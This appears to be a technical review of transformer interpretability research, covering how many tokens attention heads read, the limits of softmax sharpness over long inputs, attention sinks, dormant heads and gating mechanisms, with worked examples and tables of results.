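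That comparison was invalid because the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, the head gave a false positive for every new token, even after only five distinct tokens, and so did ordinary heads used as controls. The head was attending to everything earlier in the text, and Balogh reclassified it.

Of the three remaining heads, one follows the formula. Its false-positive rate is 62.7% with five distinct tokens, 97.3% with 20, and 100% with 50, 100 and 180. Balogh reports a perfect fit with about 5 bits (m) and 0.86 hash functions (k), but a real filter can't have 0.86 hash functions. Many other curves would also fit just as well, because three of the five measurements are at the ceiling, which leaves two informative points for two adjustable numbers. The other two heads detect repeats far too accurately for the formula to describe them. Their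 false-positive rates at 180 tokens are only 4.0% and 0.7%, while a 64-bit Bloom filter's would exceed 94%.

There is stronger evidence that three heads reliably find earlier copies of the current token. They also do so in Wikipedia text, and all three rank among the top four "duplicate-token heads", a type identified in earlier research. The Bloom-filter interpretation comes from a single author and needs independent replication, particularly as one control overturned one of the original four cases. The heads' purpose is also unclear, because replacing the outputs of the original four with averages raised perplexity more on sentences without a repeated word (13.0%) than on sentences with one (9.3%). Balogh examined where the heads attend but did not establish what their values pass on, which may be only that a match occurred.

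### What an attention map leaves open

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different weights could produce the same prediction. In Kadem and Zheng's account, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded by separating plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model actually used); attention maps can be plausible without being faithful.

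In the four-token example, moving the weight from "cat" to "The" would leave the output unchanged if both tokens had the same value. A sharp attention peak on the right answer therefore doesn't prove that the model got the answer from that token. Sceptics can't use a fixed attention pattern to prove that a head has no part in retrieval, either. For instance, the position-reading head in Bietti and colleagues' two-layer models prepares the keys for the induction head.

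### Whether a few heads matter more

Counting heads also treats them all as equally important, and the ablations suggest they aren't. A few retrieving heads could account for more of a model's performance than many averaging or positional ones. To test this, an experimenter would need to sort a trained model's heads by whether their attention weights follow a target when it moves elsewhere in the text. The experimenter would then fix each group's attention weights at their average pattern, letting the values vary and doing no further training.

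Li and colleagues' comparison of low-variance heads with random ones is close to this, but it sorts heads by how much their attention varies, regardless of why it varies, and lets the model adapt afterwards. A fair comparison would also freeze the heads of a group together, since, as Kadem and Zheng note, two heads that do the same job can each seem dispensable alone. It would also measure the loss separately on tokens that the model can predict only from something earlier in the text. If freezing a few content-following heads raised the overall loss more than freezing several times as many others from the same layers, retrieving heads would be few, as the sceptic claims, but still important. If the loss rose only on the tokens that depend on earlier text, retrieval would be a specialised function that most predictions don't need.

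## How many tokens does a trained head read?

To return one stored item, a head has to put most of its attention weight on one token or a few. This second of the five claims about retrieval is the easiest to check because it requires only the attention weights. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens each head in BERT needs to collect 90% of its weight. Many heads in the lower layers need hundreds, but many in the middle layers need 16 or fewer.

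### The 90% count in BERT

At each token, a BERT head has N attention weights, one for every position in the input. The 90% count, k, is the smallest number of these weights that add up to at least 0.90. For example, k is 1 if one token has a weight of 0.95, and 461 if 512 tokens share the weight equally.

Ramsauer and colleagues computed k for every token, head and layer across many sequences, then sorted the heads by their median k into four operating classes. These are the results for bert-base-cased, a standard BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads that reads up to 512 tokens:

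| Class | Median k | With N = 512 | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | above N/2 | 257 or more | first layer above all, and other low layers |
| II | above N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | above N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | last layers |
| IV | N/32 or less | 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues interpret k as the size of a metastable state, a fixed point of the Hopfield update that averages a group of similar patterns. At the extremes, the group contains every pattern or only one. The count doesn't depend on this interpretation, because it comes from a single pass through the softmax, without repeating the update until it converges.

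Class IV is the natural place to look for retrieval, but not every head in it returns a single item. With 512 tokens, a head that always averages 16 of them is in class IV, and so is a head that always reads exactly one. Ramsauer and colleagues grouped the two deliberately, because a Hopfield network converges after one update in both cases. The difference matters a great deal for retrieval, because an average of 16 unrelated values may be useless.

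The paper suggests that Class III heads, in the last layers, collect the information the model needs for its task, and that anyone trying to improve BERT should start with them. Counting how many tokens these heads read can't test this hypothesis about what they are for.

### When heads narrow during training

Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT, with 12 layers of four heads and inputs of 128 tokens, for 1.45 million steps. The class cut-offs are lower for shorter inputs, so class IV here means a median of four tokens or fewer. The heads began by averaging, and most later narrowed to fewer tokens. In the middle layers, heads often moved to class IV at around 9,000 to 10,000 steps, when the model's loss made its second large drop. Class IV heads then hardly changed during the rest of training, more than 99% of the steps. Heads in the last layers kept learning steadily.

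The timing suggests that the narrowing helped the model, but it's also possible that the heads simply got stuck. Ramsauer and colleagues raised this themselves, asking whether the change was functionally important or an artefact that might even do harm. To investigate, they measured how much gradient passes through each head's softmax, since the query and key matrices can learn only from what passes through. If p is the list of attention weights, the derivative of the weights with respect to the scores is the matrix

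$$J=\text{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

and they tracked its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When two tokens share all the weight, as p and 1 − p, the norm is 2p(1 − p). It is 0.5 for an even split and only 0.02 when one token has 99%. When m tokens share the weight equally, the norm is √(m − 1)/m, or 0.24 for 16 tokens and 0.09 for 128. A head that has settled on one token therefore receives almost no signal to read a different one, whether or not its choice is a good one.

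A count of 1 could mean that a head learned its lookup well or that it narrowed to one token too early in training. The drop in loss makes the first more likely for at least some of these heads, but many other things in the model were changing at the same time. A much better test would be to remove the newly narrowed heads just after the drop and check whether the loss goes back up.

### Replacing the heads that average

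If a class I head really does average over most of the input, it has little use for queries and keys. Ramsauer and colleagues proposed replacing such heads with Gaussian averaging heads, whose attention weights follow a bell curve over positions. They place the N positions at evenly spaced points s_1 to s_N between −1 and 1, and give each reading position i a learned centre μ_i and a learned width σ_i. The weight from position i to position j is then

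$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{-u_{ij}^2/2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{-u_{il}^2/2}},\qquad u_{ij}=\frac{s_j-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here u_ij is the distance from the centre to position j, measured in widths, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The words affect the output only through the values.

For an input of N tokens, the Gaussian head needs 2N parameters for its attention pattern, or 1,024 for 512 tokens. The query and key matrices of an ordinary BERT head have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304, which is 96 times as many (the paper prints 95.5). The input-independent Synthesizer of Tay and colleagues learns a separate number for every pair of positions, so it needs 262,144 for 512 tokens. It can learn any pattern, while the Gaussian head can only form a single hump at each reading position. Because the Gaussian head's parameter count grows with N, it would need more parameters than the ordinary head beyond 49,152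 tokens.

The appendix that defines the Gaussian heads gives no accuracy or perplexity for a model that uses them, so we don't know how much this replacement hurts performance. Replacing the first layer's attention with a plain average hardly raised perplexity, but doing the same to later layers raised it steeply. This fits the counts and the translation experiments of Raganato and colleagues, who fixed most encoder heads in advance with little loss in quality. Still, not every class I head should be treated as replaceable, because a head can need 300 tokens to reach 90% while which 300 it reads depends on their content.

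### The gap that long inputs require

BERT's limit of 512 tokens is low by current standards. When a head can read more tokens, it needs a wider score gap to concentrate its weight on one key. If one key scores g above N − 1 tied others, its weight is 1/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−g)), which reaches 0.90 when g = ln(9(N − 1)). Each doubling of the input therefore adds about 0.69 to the required gap.

| Readable tokens | Gap needed for a weight of 0.90 | Weight at a gap of 8.43 | Class IV limit (N/32) |
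|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.0 | 0.97 | 4 |
| 512 | 8.4 | 0.90 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 10.5 | 0.53 | 128 |
| 131,072 | 14.0 | 0.03 | 4,096 |

Llama 3.1 accepts inputs of up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, a head whose gap is just wide enough for BERT's longest input would give its target 3% of the weight. The class boundaries scale with the input length N, so a head could average 4,096 tokens at that length and still belong to class IV.

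Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that heads can't escape this indefinitely. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M. The largest exponential is then at most e^M and the sum of all n exponentials is at least n·e^m, so no weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, attention scores stay within fixed limits however long the text is. So in any head that can read the whole input, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows.

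How soon this happens depends on the spread M − m, because the bound has no effect until n exceeds e^(M−m). Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma, a family of open language models from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, ranging from 2.28 to 14.78, and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B. Even if one key had the top score and all the others tied at the bottom, a spread of 5.69 would give that key only 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens. A head with that spread would need at least 119 tokens to reach 90%, so it could barely qualify for class IV, where the limit at that length is 125. To give a single token 90%, a head would need a spread of about 10.5, nearly twice the average. The head with the widest spread in Gemma 2B could do so easily. These figures come from a single file, but they suggest that only a minority of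 Gemma's heads could pick out one token in a text of that length.

Veličković and colleagues trained a toy network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The head learned to concentrate on the right item, but only at the set sizes used in training.

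Larger weights in the query and key matrices would widen the spread, but Veličković and colleagues argue that they encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the top score. For the same reason, always taking the top-scoring item in a trained model can lower accuracy. They tried a milder correction that sharpens the softmax when the attention weights are too even, by an amount that depends on the entropy of those weights. On the toy task, accuracy with 1,024 items rose only from 53.8% to 57.7%. The correction worked better when the model could adapt to it. When Gemma 2B was fine-tuned with it on thirty algorithmic tasks, it did better than an ordinary fine-tuned version on nearly all of them.

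An older remedy multiplies every score by the logarithm of the input length N. A gap of g between the match and the other keys becomes g·ln N, so the other keys' combined weight, relative to the match's, changes from about N·e^(−g) to about N^(1−g). If g is above 1, the match's share of the weight then grows with N. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) sharpens the softmax when the inputs in a sample resemble one another, because attention is then nearly flat, but it does this in regression models, not language models. A low k can also be a malfunction. *SSA* (2025) describes how one very large score makes a head collapse onto a single token, whether or not that token is relevant.

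### Counting in GPT-type models

Burns (2024), in *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, recommends the 90% count as a way to study transformers that takes little compute. Burns calls a head's attraction schema "point-like" if its median is small and "metastable-like" if its median is relatively large, but sets no boundary between the two and reports no counts from a trained GPT-type model. Burns also warns that tokens in the input aren't really memories in the traditional sense.

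Applying the four classes to GPT-2 or Llama would take some care, because the causal mask lets the token at position i read only i tokens, itself included, so there is no single N. At the first 16 positions k can't exceed 16, so the 512-token cut-offs would put every head in class IV there. They would also make heads that average look narrower than they are. In a 512-token text, a head that always averages everything it can read has a k of about 0.9 × i, with a median of roughly 231, which puts it in class II. The same behaviour in BERT gives a k of 461, which is class I.

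Dividing each k by the number of readable tokens corrects this, but then no head could count as class IV before position 32, because even a single token is more than 1/32 of what the head can read there. The simplest solution is to leave those positions out.

The required gap also grows with position. If a head's target always scores 7 above the other tokens, the target has at least 90% of the weight up to position 122, and k is 1. By position 512, its weight has dropped to 68% and k is 352. A median over the whole text would combine these different values of k, even though the head matches its target equally well throughout.

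Nobody appears to have published the full four-class sort for a GPT-type model. The closest measurements come from engineers who want to reduce the computation for long inputs by skipping tokens with little weight. *MOIRA* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports how much of the text accounts for 95% of the attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B, measured at every generated token of 60 requests from a long-text benchmark. The average was 21.6%, with 68% in the first layer and 9% in several others.

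By Ramsauer and colleagues' fractions, the first layer would be class I, the average would be class II, and the narrower layers would be class III. These labels probably make the heads look broader than they are. Nguyen and Nguyen used a 95% threshold and counted in blocks of 64 tokens, so ten important tokens in ten different blocks count as 640. They also averaged the weights over groups of heads that share keys and values. If the heads in a group read different parts of the text, the group needs more blocks than any single head does.

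*S-HPLB* (2026) comes closer to the original definition. It counts the tokens that individual heads in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B need to reach 90%, and finds that the counts differ widely. But its purpose was to divide work evenly between processors, and it did not sort the heads by possible function. *ProxyAttn* (2025) also reports very dense attention in the first layer of a Llama model, on texts of 8,000 tokens, and *Tactic* (2025) finds that earlier layers spread their weight more than later ones. So the BERT result for the lowest layers seems to carry over to GPT-type models. The rest of the pattern, with the narrowest heads in the middle layers and broader ones at the end, remains untested in those models.

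Comparisons between models are also difficult because the first token can take much of the weight, which lowers k even when the head isn't retrieving anything. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the first token takes 65% of the weight on average in Llama-3.2-3B.

### What the count misses

A head's class can depend on the choice of 0.90. The table shows four made-up heads, each reading 512 tokens. In the first three, one key scores higher than the rest by the gap given. In the last, 16 keys tie for the highest score. The final column gives the effective number of tokens, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This number is 1 when one token has all the weight and N when all N tokens share it equally.

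| Head | Largest weight | k at 0.85 | k at 0.90 | k at 0.95 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One match, gap 9 | 0.94 | 1 (IV) | 1 (IV) | 82 (II) | 1.1 |
| One match, gap 8 | 0.85 | 1 (IV) | 163 (II) | 338 (I) | 1.4 |
| One match, gap 7 | 0.68 | 271 (I) | 352 (I) | 432 (I) | 2.1 |
| 16 matches, gap 8 | 0.06 | 14 (IV) | 15 (IV) | 16 (IV) | 16.3 |

The second head belongs to class IV, II or I depending on the threshold. At 0.90 it ranks as broader than the last head, although it gives 85% of its weight to one token and the last head gives no token more than 6%. Even the third head, which is in class I at every threshold, gives most of its weight to one token. This happens because a long tail of hundreds of tiny weights can add up to 10% of the total, and k then has to include many of them. Real tails are less even, so the jumps between thresholds would usually be smaller, but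 heads with one strong match in a long text will tend to have a similar tail. Some of the apparent averaging in class I and II heads could therefore be selective reading in which the gap between the best match and the other tokens is slightly too small for the threshold.

The median can also hide differences between a head's queries. A head might read one token on 51% of its queries and average 400 on the other 49%. Its median would be 1, which puts it in class IV. If two percent of the queries switched from reading to averaging, the median would become 360 (90% of 400) and the head would move to class I. A head that responds only to certain words would behave this way, concentrating its weight when one of them appears and spreading it otherwise. If those words are uncommon, the median describes only what the head does when they are absent.

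Ramsauer and colleagues plotted the full distribution of k for each head, which would show two separate peaks if a head had them, but their classes use only the median. There is good reason to think the variation matters. *Tactic* finds that in some heads, the spread of attention depends strongly on the token they are reading from. In Nguyen and Nguyen's data, the amount of text needed by one group of heads in one layer had a standard deviation across steps of 53% of its mean. With a budget fixed in advance for each group and large enough to cover 90% of cases, the heads read 1.73 times as much text as necessary.

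The count also ignores the size of the values. *Twilight* (2025), another method for skipping tokens, uses a similar count and shows that if a head keeps only the tokens that supply a share p of its weight, its output changes by at most (1 − p)‖V‖, where ‖V‖ measures the size of the values. With p at 0.90, the error is small if the values have similar lengths, but not if the head drops a very long one. For instance, if one token has a weight of 0.90 and a value of length 1, k is 1, so the count leaves out every other token. But a second token with a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 40 would contribute a vector of length 2 to the output, compared with 0.9 from the first.

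Even when values have equal length, a head that reads one token can return more than one item. In the memory that Burns's paper introduces, each stored pattern is linked to others, and the update can return a matching pattern together with the patterns linked to it. The output can therefore be a blend even when the softmax puts all its weight on one pattern (k = 1). Something similar can happen in a transformer, because the value at a single position may carry information that earlier layers gathered from many tokens.

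k doesn't show which tokens a head reads. *ProxyAttn* took the 1,024 tokens that one head weighted most and measured how much weight other heads gave them. The overlap was very high outside the first layer. Two heads with the same small k could be reading different tokens, or both could be reading the few tokens that nearly every head reads.

### A better classification

A better classification would record, for each query, how many tokens the head could read, which one it weighted most, and how much higher that token scored than the others. It would also record the effective number of tokens, calculated once from the weights and once from the lengths of the weighted value vectors. It would report the share of queries on which a head reads essentially one token, rather than a median, leaving out those where that token is the first in the text or a separator. This would distinguish a head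 that reads its target token on 5% of queries and is inactive on the rest from one that always averages over many tokens.

Measuring the same head at several input lengths would be even more informative. An experimenter could keep a passage fixed and add more and more unrelated text before it. If the score gap grows by about 0.69 each time the input doubles, the target's share of the weight stays about constant. If the gap stays the same, the head will gradually become an averaging head, whatever its class in a short text. With a fixed gap of 9, it would give its target 94% of the weight among 512 tokens and 7.5% among 100,000.

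## Attention sinks and dormant heads: what happens when no key matches

A head can have a 90% count of 1 without having found a matching key. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head whose query matches none of the keys must still divide its full weight among them. If the scores are all about equal, the head outputs roughly the average of all the value vectors it can read, which is usually noise to later layers. Trained models often avoid this by putting the weight on an attention sink, a token whose value vector is close to zero. A head is dormant on an input when it writes almost nothing because its weight is on the sink.

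### From separators to the first token

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded which tokens its heads attended to. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator token, which occurs twice in each passage. Evenly spread attention would give those two tokens about 1/64 of the total.

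Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to the separator is probably a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. For example, the tenth head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. It picks the right word 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word at the most common distance. When the current word isn't a noun, this head mostly attends to the separator. The separators don't seem to collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If they did, attention from a separator should spread widely across the passage, but more than 90% of it goes to the two separators themselves.

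They also measured how much BERT's loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, it hardly responded to changes in the weight on separators. Short value vectors would produce this result, because the gradient for a weight is the dot product of the value vector the head writes and the gradient at the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* confirms that separators tend to have shorter vectors where their attention weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. Word frequency can't explain the correlation for separators, even though BERT generally gives common words shorter vectors, because the measurements being compared are all of the same token.

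In GPT-type models the sink is usually the first token, which is the only token that every position can read. Xiao and colleagues (2023) called it an attention sink and suggested that models dump unnecessary attention there (recounted in Guo, Pai and colleagues, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024). OLMo, an open language model, has no special start-of-text token, and most of its heads use whatever word comes first as the sink. Periods and other delimiters can also become sinks.

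### A toy model with an idle head

Guo and colleagues reproduced the sink in a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. They trained it on text with 64 distinct characters, in which most characters follow the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. Three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. The character after a trigger always copies the one before it, so "he" is always followed by "h".

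The feed-forward layer can learn the letter pairs by itself, because they depend only on the current character. Copying requires the attention head, because the character to copy is at the previous position. In the trained model, the head attends to the previous position when the current character is a trigger and to the start-of-text token otherwise. That token has the shortest value vector in the text.

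An ablation confirmed that the head handles copying after triggers and the feed-forward layer handles letter-pair predictions. Removing the head made the model's predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but didn't change its letter-pair predictions. Those became nearly random without the feed-forward layer, while copying stayed much better than chance.

To explain why the sink forms, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model late in training, when the feed-forward layer already predicts the letter pairs perfectly. At a non-trigger character, let the sink's score be α and the scores of the other M tokens 0. If β is the sink's value, M_k the number of times character k has occurred, and ξ_k the amount by which reading k raises the prediction of k, the head adds

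$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta+\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

to the prediction, where e_k is the vector with a 1 for character k and 0 elsewhere. The prediction was already correct, so this can only do harm, unless it raises every character's score by the same amount.

Training can reduce the harm by raising α, which dilutes the contribution of the other tokens, or by adjusting β to cancel that contribution. Suppose the text so far contains eight a's and two b's, and each ξ is 1. With e^α = 90, the sink has 90% of the weight, and the other tokens add 0.08 to the score for "a" and 0.02 to the score for "b". A sink value of (−0.089, −0.022) cancels this, since 0.9 times that value is about (−0.08, −0.02). With e^α = 990, the sink has 99% of the weight, and a value of (−0.008, −0.002) is enough. A heavier sink needs a smaller value, and a smaller value makes it safe to put more weight on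 the sink. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

They prove that if β is the same for every character, α grows like ½ log t, where t is training time. The attention weight on other tokens then shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so halving it takes about four times as much training. They also prove that the model can reach the lowest loss at any α if β compensates. A strong sink is therefore not necessary for the lowest loss, although real training runs on the task ended with one.

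Guo and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. The model learned both parts of the task within about 200 steps and formed no sink.

### Active on code, dormant on prose

Llama 2 7B, a full-size language model, has a head that behaves much like the one in the toy model. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia text but to other tokens in GitHub code. Setting its output to zero substantially worsened predictions on code but hardly affected predictions on Wikipedia text. They chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to describe. They report that many other heads switch between active and dormant, but the conditions are often harder to interpret.

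They also followed the sink through OLMo's training, using the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the period soon received at least 90% of the attention combined, and this continued for the rest of training. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors became much smaller than those of the other tokens, while the first token's score kept rising relative to the others, as mutual reinforcement predicts.

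In the trained model, Guo and colleagues appended each of 128 random tokens to that text and measured how strongly each one matched the earlier keys. The scores varied much less for sinks than for ordinary tokens. A head can therefore use the sink's score as a nearly fixed threshold that other keys' scores must exceed.

### The sink as a threshold

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the threshold from the softmax. If token 0 is the sink and its value is approximately zero, the head's output is

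$$o=(1-A_0)\sum_{j\ge 1}\tilde A_j v_j,\qquad 1-A_0=\sigma\Big(\ln\sum_{j\ge 1}e^{s_j}-s_0\Big)$$

where A_0 is the weight on the sink, the s_j are the scores, the Ã_j are the weights of the other tokens rescaled to sum to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The factor 1 − A_0 works like a volume control, or gate. It is nearly closed when the sink's score is well above the combined scores of the other tokens, and nearly open when it is well below.

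Take 512 tokens, with a score of 8 for the sink and 0 for the rest, except for one key that may match:

| Score of the matching key | Weight on the sink | Weight on the match | Weight on the other 510 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no match) | 0.85 | less than 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.98 | less than 0.01 |

When no key matches, the head writes an average over the text, scaled down to 15%. When a key matches strongly, it gets almost all of the weight. The sink's share of the weight shrinks as the text gets longer, as it would with any fixed score gap. Among 100,000 tokens that all score 0, a sink with a score of 8 gets only 3% of the weight, so the head mostly averages the text. The head would need a higher sink score to stay dormant in long documents.

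A sink also needs a key and a value that are very different, since the key must match nearly every query while the value stays close to zero. In the strict Hopfield case, where the same pattern serves as both key and value, a pattern near zero would score near zero against any query. It could attract most of the weight only if all the other patterns scored well below zero. Sinks are therefore clear evidence that training can separate keys from values, though here the separation lets the head return almost nothing.

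### What a sink does to the 90% count

A small change in the sink's score can move a dormant head from one operating class to another. The table shows three counting methods for a head that attends over 512 tokens, with most of its weight on a sink and the rest spread evenly.

| What is counted | k | Class | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, 0.85 on the sink | 172 | II | 1.4 |
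| All tokens, 0.92 on the sink | 1 | IV | 1.2 |
| The 511 other tokens, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 460 | I | 511 |

In the first case, the sink's weight is 0.05 short of 0.90, and the other tokens have only about 0.0003 each, so 171 of them are needed to make up the difference. In the second case, the sink reaches 0.90 by itself. The sink's score is about 8.0 above the others in the first case and 8.7 in the second, so a difference of 0.7 moves the head from class II to class IV, even though the head retrieves nothing in any of the three cases.

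Leaving out the sink keeps the head from looking selective, but makes it seem to average the whole text at full strength, when it writes only 15% or 8% of that average. An accurate description includes both the weight on the sink and how the remaining weight is spread.

The BERT results probably include some heads of this kind. Ramsauer and colleagues found that class IV heads, which attend to the fewest tokens, were most common in layers 6 to 8. These are among the layers where Clark and colleagues found over half of the attention on separators. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the two separators has a k of 1 or 2, like a head that attends to the one word matching its query. Some class IV heads must match content, as the verb-finding head in layer 8 shows, but we can't tell how many from the class alone.

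### How many heads can be zeroed

First-token attention is an unreliable sign that a head is doing nothing. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 possible signs in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Some were based on the attention weights, such as the average weight on the first token or how concentrated the weights were. Others were based on the length of the value vectors or of the head's output. For six of the 12, they divided each head's measurement by the average for its layer, because typical lengths differ greatly between layers.

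For each input, the researchers used a measure to select heads, set those heads' outputs to zero, and then scored the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the largest average share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
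| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13% | 5.76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The most reliable sign was a short output relative to other heads in the same layer. It was the best measure for eight models and among the top three for 13. The comparison is somewhat unfair to first-token attention because the second column shows the best of 11 measures, chosen separately for each model, but the gap for the OLMo models is too wide for that to be the main reason.

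In one OLMo model, the 15% of heads with the most first-token attention on MMLU included some that gave the first token as little as 8% of their attention weight, which is hardly a sink. Heads with small output norms may attend to several tokens with small value vectors, or have no large value vectors at all. So some dormant heads have no first-token sink, and some heads that attend heavily to the first token still contribute something.

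Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the heads anew for every input, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that one could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads, or that the other 88% retrieve. MMLU questions are also short, so a head that finds names in long documents could look inactive throughout the test. Fu and colleagues cite this study and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* for the claim that models keep their accuracy with over 25% of heads zeroed, but the highest figure in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' comparison is 20.6%, for another OLMo model.

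Fu and colleagues tested the near-zero values more directly by setting the first token's value to exactly zero. In Qwen3-8B, doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their weight left the average score on nine benchmarks essentially unchanged (70.38 against 70.36). Doing it in every head lowered the average to 64.10 and MMLU from 75.42 to 50.27, so some of the other heads evidently depend on the first token's value. Fu and colleagues call the effect of zeroing it in all heads negligible, which is roughly true of Qwen3-14B, where the average fell from 66.91 to 65.90, but not of Qwen3-8B.

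### Other explanations for sinks

Gu and colleagues (2024) studied what makes sinks necessary and found, according to Guo and colleagues' summary, that replacing the softmax with a sigmoid can prevent them in models with up to a billion parameters. A sigmoid converts each score to a weight separately, so all the weights can be small at once. This fits well with the no-match explanation, in which a sink takes the surplus weight when no key matches, because there is no surplus if the weights don't have to sum to 1. But it would also fit any other explanation in which heads sometimes need to write less.

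Barbero and colleagues (2025) propose that sinks limit over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. This overlaps with the no-match explanation, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink mixes almost nothing. But if heads attend to sinks because no key matches, adding a matching token to the text should move weight away from the sink. If sinks prevent over-mixing, their strength should depend more on how much averaging the model would otherwise do, and so on its depth and the length of its texts.

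*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested several possible causes by training seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models and changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table is based on a measure from Gu and colleagues, which counts a head as a sink head if its average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
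|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 128 entries per key, texts of up to 4,096 tokens | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 32 entries per key | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
| 8 entries per key | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Texts of up to 1,024 tokens | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |

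The sink ratio was much higher in models with larger keys. Smaller keys also reduce a model's total attention capacity, but the effect persisted when that total was held fixed. The ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 entries and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256 entries. Sun and colleagues explain this geometrically, arguing that with more entries, a head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others and close to most queries. This shows what a model needs to build a sink, but is compatible with any account of what the sink is for.

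A model's largest activations mark the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so attention in the early layers applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. The map moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies enormously in a few entries. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered this when placed first. Normalisation then rescales the vector, and the few huge entries dominate it, so nearly any first token ends up with the same key. Because this key carries almost no information about the token, it is a stable target for heads whose queries match no other key.

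These massive activations help produce sinks in ordinary models, but sinks can form without them. Extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues also found that, in small models, a different training algorithm removed the large activations but not the sinks.

The results on text length are harder to reconcile with a simple version of either explanation. If sinks prevented over-mixing, one might expect longer texts to increase the sink ratio, but raising the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens didn't. Sinks nearly disappeared when only late positions counted towards the loss, even though heads surely fail to find matches in long texts too. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads that mainly read nearby tokens to ignore distant ones, and that models develop them for predictions with little preceding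 text, which is a narrower purpose than handling any failed match. Models trained only on late positions may also have some other way of keeping a head's output small, such as reading several tokens with small values. The sink ratio wouldn't detect that, since it measures only attention to the first token.

### Giving heads another way to write nothing

If models use the first token to switch heads off, a built-in way to switch them off should make that use unnecessary. Recent models have two such mechanisms. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, adds a learned number to the sum in the softmax's denominator. This number takes up attention weight like an extra token but has no value vector. Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba, multiplies a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, calculated from the residual stream at the reading position.

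*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with gates of the second kind had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, whether or not they divided their feed-forward layers among specialised "experts". Sun and colleagues got nearly the same result in their seven-billion-parameter models. A separate gate for each head reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4%, and one for each entry of the output reduced it to 4.5%, with hardly any change in perplexity. They describe the sinks as entirely eliminated, which slightly overstates the reduction.

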